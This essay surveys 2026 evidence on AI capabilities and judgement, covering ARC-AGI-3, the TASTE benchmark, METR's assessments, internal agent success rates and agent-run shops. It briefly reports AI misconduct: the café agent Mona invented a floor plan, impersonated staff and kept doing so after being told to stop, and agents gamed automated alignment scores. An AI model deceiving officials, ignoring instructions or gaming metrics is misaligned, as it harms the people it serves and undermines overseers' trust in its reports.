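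Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the other.

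TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The harness also makes a large difference, since even with its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous harness, well above its best result in the standard one. Much of Astra's apparent inability to understand new situations was difficulty remembering what it had already worked out.

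ARC Prize had expected people to keep finishing the games in fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish them, but that prediction failed within months. Dreyfus's old argument also looks weaker, since a system with no body or upbringing picked out the relevant features of worlds it had never seen. People still seem to be cheaper, but the gap is closing. The Foundation paid participants roughly $13 per game they attempted. A full run with GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000, while GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run in November cost about $4,100.

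The games are unfamiliar but otherwise not very ambiguous. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. By contrast, an agent planning rides can't discover the dispatcher's 10:00 deadline by experimenting unless it strands some passengers. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Together, the results on the games and on asking suggest that current models are good at finding out what they can learn by exploring and much worse at finding out what only another person knows.

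### Clear tasks that models still get wrong

Some remaining failures have nothing to do with ambiguity. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answers one correctly also answers the others correctly.

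The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The top models could answer every group of questions in at least some attempts, but not consistently.

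Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits METR's finding that time horizons were far shorter on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. Models fail at simple things less often than these results suggest, because the researchers built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

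### Reports from users

Some users say that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, is bad at understanding what they want, though these reports are anecdotal. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi collected reactions to the model and concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched to it, and the team found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. One user prefers Astra for most purposes but not for open-ended design.

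Others were enthusiastic, especially about mathematics, and one said it had finished a project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. People who post about a new model are not a random sample, and some may be comparing it with one whose habits they already know. One test quoted in the same newsletter was also favorable. Astra reportedly improved by a large margin on healthcare and insurance tasks because it asked for permission before acting.

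## Tests of judgement where there is no answer key

The person running a test knows the right answer when a user leaves something out of a request, but for many professional decisions nobody knows it. A research manager who chooses between two projects may find out years later whether the chosen one worked, but will probably never learn what the other would have produced. To test this kind of judgement, researchers usually ask experts what they would choose and count how often a model agrees, but experts often disagree with each other.

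*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to test defences that do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

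### The best score a perfect judge could get

Suppose 80% of experts prefer proposal A to proposal B. Two experts picked at random will agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time, and no model can do better. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular proposal in every pair, the agreement rate a is m² + (1 − m)². Solving for m gives the best possible score:

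m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This assumes that experts are equally divided on every pair. At the other extreme, they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the best possible score is then the same as the agreement rate. The true limit should be somewhere between the two:

| Judgements in TASTE | Agreement between researchers | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 53% to 62% |
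| Those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 68% to 80% |
| The pairs in the final test | 77% | 77% to 87% |

On the unfiltered judgements, a model with perfect knowledge of expert opinion might score only 60%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. The filtering makes the test usable but removes the close calls, which are presumably the hardest part of a research manager's job.

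The 77% is an estimate of how often another expert would agree with the chosen answers, so a model could beat it by predicting the majority view better than a typical expert does. But a model could also score lower because it picked the better proposal. Suppose that in every pair, 87% of experts prefer the same proposal, but in a fifth of the pairs that majority prefers the one that would turn out worse. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match the experts only about 72% of the time, less often than another expert would.

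Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Experiments could eventually settle those disagreements. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More data won't settle these cases, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get them right.

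### How models did on TASTE

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, the highest score of the 19 models tested. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest score was about 41%.

On 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin will usually score between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5 was barely outside that range. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one reached 60%. Distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing would take roughly 200 independent pairs. The TASTE pairs are not independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them.

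There is better evidence that Fable 5 scored above chance. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60% in one version of the test and from 46% to 58% in another, where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real too. Allowing only for sampling error, Fable 5's score is between 50% and 70%, and the researchers' is between 68% and 86%.

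A score as low as 41% is most likely bad luck. A score far below 50% would mean that a model consistently disagreed with the researchers, so reversing its answers would predict theirs well. The models came out between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and all except Fable 5 scored within the range of chance, so TASTE shows no clear upward trend in research judgement over those months. But with only 92 pairs, the test could easily miss an improvement of ten percentage points.

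Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions for both the researchers and the models said not to focus on how well it did so. The models still gave this a lot of weight when comparing two answers to the same question. Hiding the question raised their scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Some models' choices also changed when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

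Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects. Kimi K3 reached 66% with examples and the scoring instructions, while Opus 5 did worse with examples than without. The models' explanations suggest that they often worked out which techniques particular researchers liked. A model could score well that way without being any better at judging research, and this is a risk in any test scored against people's opinions.

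The conditions were also poor for careful judgement. A LessWrong commenter on TASTE calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time for discussion, and objected that Fable 5 had written little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A funder deciding whether to pay for months of work would probably spend longer. More time might raise the researchers' agreement with each other, the model's score, or both.

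*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. With that many proposals, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points instead of 10. The larger sample doesn't remove the limit set by disagreement, because conference reviewers disagree too.

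### METR's two judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tested judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations in one task and scored philosophical arguments in the other. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff rated none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored the arguments less well than people did.

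"None useful" leaves out the trend. According to the same summary, METR described the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 on evaluation design as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can hold if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use. Together, they suggest that models have improved at evaluation design but are not yet ready to do the job.

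A score of zero is stronger evidence when more designs were judged. If METR's staff rejected all five designs, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 45%. If they rejected all 100, it would be at most about 3%. Most people's ideas for new evaluations are probably not worth building either, so it would also help to know how many first drafts by METR's own researchers would pass. A fair comparison would mix those drafts with the other designs and hide who wrote each one.

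The argument-scoring task probably uses a dataset that METR had already used in September 2026 to test Opus 5.5 before its release. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as whether it attacks something central to the position, how strong the attack is, and whether its claims are correct. These ratings give more detail than asking which of two texts is better, since a critique can be entirely correct and still miss the main point.

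*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores a model's ratings of a critique with a loss, which is a weighted sum of the differences between those ratings and a reference human rater's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall rating counts for 50%, centrality multiplied by strength for 20%, clarity and correctness for 10% each, and two smaller qualities for 5% each. If the human finds the critique unclear, only the overall rating and clarity count. Suppose the human gives a critique 0.6 overall, 0.8 for centrality, 0.5 for strength and 0.8 for correctness. If the model gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9 and agrees on everything else, its loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The model would be penalised in the same way if its ratings differed because it had spotted a flaw the human missed.

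Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores on the dataset rise with their general capabilities. This is evidence against the view that models improve on well-specified tasks without improving at judgement, and it seems to conflict with the lack of a clear trend on TASTE. One reason for the difference may be that the dataset has about ten times as many items as TASTE, which makes a trend easier to see. Another may be that an argument can be judged mostly from its text, whereas judging a research proposal requires predicting what would happen if someone carried it out. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

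### When experts prefer the model's work

Experts sometimes prefer AI's open-ended work to a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, they rated GPT-5.2 Pro's documents and spreadsheets at least as good as the professional's on most tasks. An expert can judge most of what matters about a price quote for a client by reading it, but the value of a research idea takes longer to become clear.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers to write research ideas and to review human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The ideation–execution gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's ideas no longer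 scored higher. Experts' first impressions had therefore been too favourable to the model. TASTE relies on similar first impressions, although all of its proposals come from a model.

Another approach is to use later events as the answer key. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, a test based on how quickly papers gather citations. It concludes that leading models were not superhuman on this test, but calls it "dicey" to claim that they were worse than people. Citations also depend on fashion and on how famous the authors are, so they are a rough guide to which ideas were good.

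### Research with a measurable result

AI has done much better at research whose results a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce bad behaviour in small language models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

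Each method's score depended on how much of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. For example, a method that raises a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. The total was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

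For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the research team carried them out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers' ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents' methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

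Opus 4.8 is also one of the models whose TASTE scores were indistinguishable from guessing, so the same model can fail to predict which proposals experts prefer and still produce better results than experts' ideas do. The obvious explanation is that the agents could test their ideas. They tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best, so they didn't need to know in advance which would work. If each method had a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, and the chances were independent, 150 attempts would give a 95% chance that at least one did. Testing many methods can make up for poor judgement, but it isn't practical when a single attempt takes months or nobody agrees on how to score the result.

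Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. People who could run 150 experiments might have done much better too. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. The behaviours were well studied, so the agents had many published methods to adapt. 98% of the agents' proposals for reducing agreement with users' false beliefs used the same basic training method.

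The contrast might also reflect the limits of the human researchers' judgement. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 more times, starting each run from one of the human ideas, and the agents did about as well as when they chose their own direction, so expert guidance added little in this setting. Together with the 53% agreement rate in TASTE, this suggests that experts may not judge research ideas very accurately, as Meehl found for other kinds of expert prediction. If so, a low score for agreeing with experts is weaker evidence that models choose badly.

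Even measurable research depends on somebody choosing the right measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three sets of experiments at Arcadia Impact, found that agents often raised the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task. The experiments also produced so much technical output that researchers reading it often formed wrong impressions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automating safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. This risk is greater where only human judgement can catch an agent's mistakes.

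A fairer test of judgement would be to carry out the TASTE proposals, then see whether the models or the researchers had predicted more accurately which were worth doing. TASTE is based on human-written proposals for four-month projects with one or two researchers each. Carrying out 50 projects of that size would take 200 to 400 researcher-months, and experts would still have to judge which results mattered.

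## Success rates of AI agents inside companies and small businesses

The tasks that researchers at AI companies give to agents can be vague, depend on recent conversations with colleagues, or even be impossible. Records of these tasks therefore include some of the ambiguity that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published figures from their own records in 2026. At OpenAI, success rates doubled in seven months but were still well below what people would expect from benchmark scores. A few agents have also run shops and events, where they had to decide for themselves what needed doing.

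### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company scores its agents. OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the records of other agents' work. It groups the requests by the estimated time a person would have needed to complete them. Most of METR's times for its longest tasks are also estimates.

OpenAI leaves requests with an uncertain outcome out of its success rate. This probably removes many of the ambiguous ones, because a failed software test leaves a record, while advice about which experiment to run next may not. Leaving these requests out also makes the success rate less certain. If a fifth of the requests had no clear outcome and 46% of the others succeeded, the rate for all requests could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

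A second report, *Research acceleration*, followed in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

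OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents working alone completed only about a third of much shorter tasks, so the claim is plausible only if it allows for some help or many failures.

#### Success by type of work

Success rates varied widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for three broad categories, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates for two narrower categories that are not in OpenAI's own summary. Some of the categories may overlap.

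| Work | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | The Russian article |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | The Russian article |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% | OpenAI |

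Communication is closer to the top of this table and code closer to the bottom, the reverse of what we'd expect if AI did best wherever a computer can check the result. Communication requests may simply be shorter, and a classifier may count a message as a success because nobody complained about it. The code that runs models for users also has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so passing a test may not be enough. The table suggests that clear feedback is only one of the things that make work easy for agents, but it doesn't show that they handle ambiguity well.

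#### What the staff said

OpenAI's researchers mostly did the ambiguous part of the job themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced between January and August. In interviews for the November report, staff said agents were worse than people at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction.

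Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers working on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from text) credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

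These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that grew out of a conversation is hard to divide. But an outside experiment suggests the same thing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with thousands of dollars and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them because of poor data. They also left more than half of one of their budgets unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts, and may have preferred their own approach.

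Agents can be very useful to a researcher even if they fail half the time. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, so a failure didn't leave them waiting. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both polls asked about hypothetical choices.

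### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam converted the companies' records into time horizons. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes for Google, from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

For the benchmark comparison, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on about 40 benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. This rule gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the one in its records, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer than the one in its records. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records rose much more slowly than the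 benchmark trend between June and October.

#### Who the human is

METR's times come mostly from outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's time estimates assume an employee who knows the code, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and concludes that much of the gap remains, but little of it would remain if the difference were 18-fold.

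The correction may not apply, because OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time "a human" would take. Even if it does, the gap still matters to an employer, because the agent would take over work from people who know the code.

#### An estimate against a record

The nine-hour and six-hour horizons come from a rule of thumb, not from tests. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's nine minutes. Mythos Preview comes from a different company and is older than the models OpenAI was using in October, so its horizon is probably too short for a fair comparison. Still, an error of only five points in the index would halve or double Naam's gap.

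#### Requests that nobody could complete

Some requests are impossible, or too unclear for anyone to tell what would count as success. These requests can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If 15% of requests can't succeed, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the agent can only reach those higher odds on tasks a quarter as long.

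Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and says this hardly changes his conclusions. Some allowance is fair, since a person would also fail at an impossible task. But a good employee would notice the problem and say so. An agent that instead spends an hour on the request has failed at part of the job, and Naam's adjustment also stops counting that failure.

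#### 50% or 80%

The claim that the gap is growing depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's published rates are enough for a rough check. Put each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
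| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about 3.9-fold over the same seven months. The gap therefore grew about threefold at 80% success, but only about 1.5-fold at 50%.

The 80% horizon hardly moved because agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattens the curve of success rate against task length, which limits gains in the 80% horizon even when agents improve at every task length. Both 80% figures are also extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those used to fit the curve.

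Anyone who wants to leave agents unattended has reason to worry about the slow growth in Naam's 80% horizon, which fits the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that reliability improves slowly. The 50% horizon matters more to someone who checks the output, and it has been doubling about every five months. That is slower than on METR's tasks, but if that pace continued, the horizon would still grow about fivefold by the following autumn.

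#### What people choose to delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, which could distort the trend in either direction. Researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which raises the success rate even if the models don't improve. At the rates in the table above, the overall success rate would be 52% if half of the requests were for monitoring training runs and half for code that runs models for users, and 66% if three quarters were for monitoring.

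But OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that users gave Codex longer and harder tasks as it got better at working alone, and that by May 2026 more than 70% had given it a task that would take a person over an hour. If researchers also ask for harder things within each length of task, the recorded success rate will understate how much the models have improved. OpenAI could separate the effect of better models from that of harder requests by giving its October models the same requests that researchers made in March.

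Naam's claim about the level of performance is well supported. At OpenAI and Google, agents can't be trusted to finish nearly as many hours of work as benchmarks suggest, at least by the standard of someone who already knows the job. It is less certain that the gap is growing, because the evidence is a few months of data from one company, whose researchers were changing what they asked for.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

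Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises.

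According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In one example of leading, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

Anthropic's 26% is not a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) explains that the index weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the index sorts tasks into levels, it can also make steady progress look sudden. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved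 many of them to AL4 at once.

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses research directions. Wiblin reports that the company picked out cases where its researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, and that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction in 64% of them. It would have done so in only 20% of the cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well. The 20% figure is much closer to what a company would get by letting the model decide, since researchers presumably don't go wrong most of the time. AI models judged which direction was better, though they could see how the research had turned out.

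### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside assessment of how fast an AI company is progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined staff surveys, training and computing records, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

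METR's overall best guess is that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

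METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). Taken at face value, that means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If someone writes code 12 times faster but still waits a week for an experiment to run, the project finishes only a little sooner.

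Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

#### Is the acceleration real?

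METR lists several ways it could be wrong. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it was. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Readers can't judge most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it could help other companies go faster.

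In July, Wiblin, an outsider, had read the earlier data differently. He noted that Anthropic's scores had jumped with Mythos and then resumed growing at their old rate, and he suspected that the jump came from training an unusually large model. Zvi accepts that this view is still defensible based on public models alone, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two findings are compatible because a company can also spend on staff and computing power for experiments.

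The acceleration was larger than some close observers had expected. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

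This is evidence against the view that progress has been slower than expected. The index hardly covers ambiguous work, so it provides little evidence about progress there. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before at clear tasks and at the old rate on everything else, the gap between the two is growing faster than it was.

### Agents in charge of a business

Some researchers have given agents a whole business or project to run. These trials are best read as case reports, because each follows a few agents in one setting, with no human manager doing the same job for comparison. They are useful for showing what goes wrong when nobody divides the work into tasks first. Apart from Project Vend, the results below come from Wiblin and run to early July 2026.

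#### Vending machines

In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It had to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Newer models, which also had better tools and stricter procedures, did better in a second phase, but staff could still persuade them to make bad deals.

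Vending-Bench 2 simulates similar work. The model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000, so the models went from about 2% of that to about 17%.

That is rapid improvement at a task with many possible actions and no list of steps. However, the $60,000 is an estimate, and a good score requires odd behaviour, such as haggling suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only expensive items like family-sized bags of crisps. Models tend to miss this because they don't work out how the game rewards them. Some newer models also scored worse than older ones because their developers had trained them to be more ethical, and the best strategy is ruthless.

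#### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then put agents in charge of real premises. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. It found electricity and broadband suppliers, dealt with Swedish officials, and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. Most days it orders the coffee and food in time.

On some days the AI agent forgets, and the café has nothing to sell. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them, and when fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it bought canned ones for the sandwiches. It submitted an invented floor plan with its application for outdoor seating. It pretended to be an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

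Few of these mistakes came from ambiguity. The ordering deadline and the instruction to stop impersonating people were both clear. The eggs are a better example of ambiguity, because Mona had to notice for itself that the café had no way to cook them. A calendar with reminders might prevent many of the missed orders, but no similar tool would prevent the invented floor plan.

The café took in $10,378 in about two months, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. If all the sales revenue reached the account, the café spent about $26,000, or $2.50 for every dollar it earned. Some of that presumably went to opening costs, which a human owner would also have paid.

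#### A shop in San Francisco

Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco. It handles daily operations fairly well, apart from some trouble with staff schedules. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom and put the spares on sale.

Over about three months, the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Luna's neglect of strategy is more revealing than the loss, and it fits the sceptics' argument better than any other failure in these trials. Wiblin reports that Luna gives almost no thought to what kind of shop to run or how the shop might ever make a profit. Customers and baristas always ask about the day's problems, but nobody asks Luna to think about strategy on any particular day.

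#### Events and fundraising

The AI Village gives groups of models real-world projects to work on, together or alone. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers to a newsletter. Another 23 people attended an event they organised in a San Francisco park.

Earlier models often forgot what they were doing or acted on facts they had made up, and they couldn't achieve anything until people stepped in. Newer ones stay on track much better but spend too much time planning and too little acting. Wiblin describes the change across all these trials as a move from catastrophic failure to mere failure. Drawing 23 guests to a first event might satisfy someone who organized it around a day job, but the agents had no other work. The models and the technical setup changed along with the projects, so we can't tell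 from the Village how fast agents are improving.

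## Trials with workers and employment figures

Most AI at work helps a person who already knows the job and who supplies the missing context and checks the result. Randomised trials measure how much this helps. A well-known trial from 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower, but later trials mostly found gains. AI's effects on employment figures are still small overall, but clearer among young workers and in a few occupations, such as call-centre work.

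### METR's trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

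The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts also expected too much of AI, forecasting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They were wrong only about the effect of AI, perhaps because some of them found that using it took less effort.

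Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they said it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the projects. That fits the argument that missing context holds AI back, but Becker and colleagues looked at about 20 possible causes in a small sample and call this part of their analysis speculative.

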